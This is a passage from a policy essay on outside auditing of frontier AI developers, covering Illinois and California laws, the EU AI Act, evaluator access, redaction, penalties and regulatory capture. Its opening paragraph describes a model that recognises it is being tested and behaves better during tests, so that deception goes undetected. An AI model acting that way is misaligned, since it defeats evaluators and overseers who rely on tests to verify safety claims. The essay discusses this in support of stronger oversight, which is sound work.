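Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access, which lets them inspect and alter a model's internal workings, to check developers' specific safety claims. Suppose a developer claims that its model doesn't deceive its users, and an outsider runs 1,000 test conversations and finds no deception. The claim may still be false if the model can recognise a test and behave better during it. With white-box access, the outsider could suppress whatever inside the model registers that it is being tested, and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo warns that without such access it may soon be hard for governments or other outsiders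 to verify rigorous claims that a model will stay under control. Apollo would get some of the work that deeper access would create, but its argument doesn't depend on who does that work.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded evaluators begin with three subjects: how a company monitors the agents it uses internally, what it prevents those agents from doing, and whether its models behave as intended. The paper proposes the following terms:

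- Evaluators get the same access as employees who do comparable work, and the company gives a reason if it refuses a request.
- The work is continuous, with targeted investigations after serious incidents.
- Evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months, including recommendations that the company hasn't yet carried out.
- The company can redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and evaluators disclose whether a redaction affects their conclusions.
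- Serious unresolved problems go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government.

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic did not meet two of these terms, because it ran for a fixed period and Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

To reassure nervous developers, the paper suggests that contracts could let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. This would weaken the paper's other suggestions, because companies would be most tempted to withdraw when the findings were bad. The published reports would then make developers as a group look safer than they were, even if every report was accurate. Requiring evaluators to announce each assessment when it starts would reduce the problem, because readers could see which ones never produced a report.

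### Bias, energy and labour

These laws and agreements mostly concern catastrophic risk, so they do little about the topics that release reports leave out. The Illinois Act does not require reporting on bias, energy use or the people who label data. The White House accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and hacking. The EU code names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

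The main exception is the EU AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the model's known or estimated energy consumption and any methods they used to detect bias in the training data. Developers give this documentation to regulators on request and don't have to publish it. A developer can therefore comply with the Act and still score 0 for environmental cost, because the raters saw only public documents. The Act doesn't require figures on labellers' pay or conditions.

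SB 813 could eventually cover some of these topics. Earlier versions of the bill named risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it now refers to "the risks posed by an AI system" without listing them, so California could approve an organisation that specialises in bias. But nobody has to hire the approved organisations, so this would help only if customers or courts began to expect their reports.

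*Frontier AI Auditing*, among the most ambitious proposals, proposes that audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. Auditors could examine some forms of bias under unintended behaviour, but the proposal leaves out energy and labour.

A government with few experts may reasonably put catastrophes first. But if companies test mainly what helps the business or what regulation requires, as one interviewee suggested, the new laws will improve reporting on weapons and cyberattacks and may leave staff less time to work on bias. A law could easily require energy and labour data as well, because developers and their contractors already hold most of the records and no new test would be needed.

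### Objections and replies

The thresholds in the state laws largely spare small developers compliance costs they might be unable to afford. In Illinois, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't need an audit, and its report on a new model can be limited to basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. One possible problem is that a small company that adapts a very large open-weight model might count as a frontier developer, because the count of 10^26 calculations includes the model's original training. Even then, only the lighter duties would apply to it.

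With large developers, the bigger problem may be that the penalties are too small. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, which is 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and negligible for the biggest developers. A company that feared an embarrassing audit could find it cheaper to pay the penalty, though the state's attorney general would have to sue to collect it, and the lawsuit would attract attention.

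An audit can become a box-ticking routine that changes nothing. The usual example is New York City's law on hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). Illinois runs a similar risk because auditors check companies against frameworks the companies wrote.

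*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting auditors choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. It also proposes a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. This would help with careless auditors, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out a scientific problem it wouldn't solve: it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A law that specified today's tests in detail would soon require bad ones. Leaving the methods open, as Illinois and California do, avoids this but gives companies more influence over what counts as good practice.

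**Regulatory capture.** Companies could use their influence to turn outside assessment into protection for themselves. Earlier versions of SB 813 show how this might happen. One would have given developers a defence against injury lawsuits if an approved body had certified the model, and a later one would have made courts presume that such a developer had taken reasonable care. Either version would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't decide it.

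The industry still has a formal role in California, where working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. That is hard to avoid because so much of the expertise is in those companies, but competitors may watch each other closely. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Governments could also restrict when evaluators can go to work for companies they have evaluated. In the US, for example, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined.

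**Confidential findings.** If the developer can redact the report, readers may be unable to tell whether an audit found anything serious. Illinois allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must keep the original and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what kind of information it removed and why. Redacting a finding only because it was embarrassing would be illegal, but could go undetected. State officials can request a copy, but it may have the same redactions, so the auditor may be the only outsider who has read the full report.

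Developers reply that evaluators would otherwise get less access, because no company will show its most sensitive systems to someone who might publish the details. This argument has some merit, and auditors in other industries also work with confidential material. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes publishing a redacted version of the report and sending the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Those regulators could then at least compare the two versions.

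Developers also point out that voluntary evaluation can put the companies that accept it at a disadvantage. An evaluator may find a fault that damages the company's reputation or becomes evidence in a lawsuit, while a rival that refused outside evaluation appears to have no faults. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that this could discourage companies from taking part. This risk is one of the better arguments for a legal requirement, because willing companies aren't at a disadvantage if every large developer has to undergo an audit.
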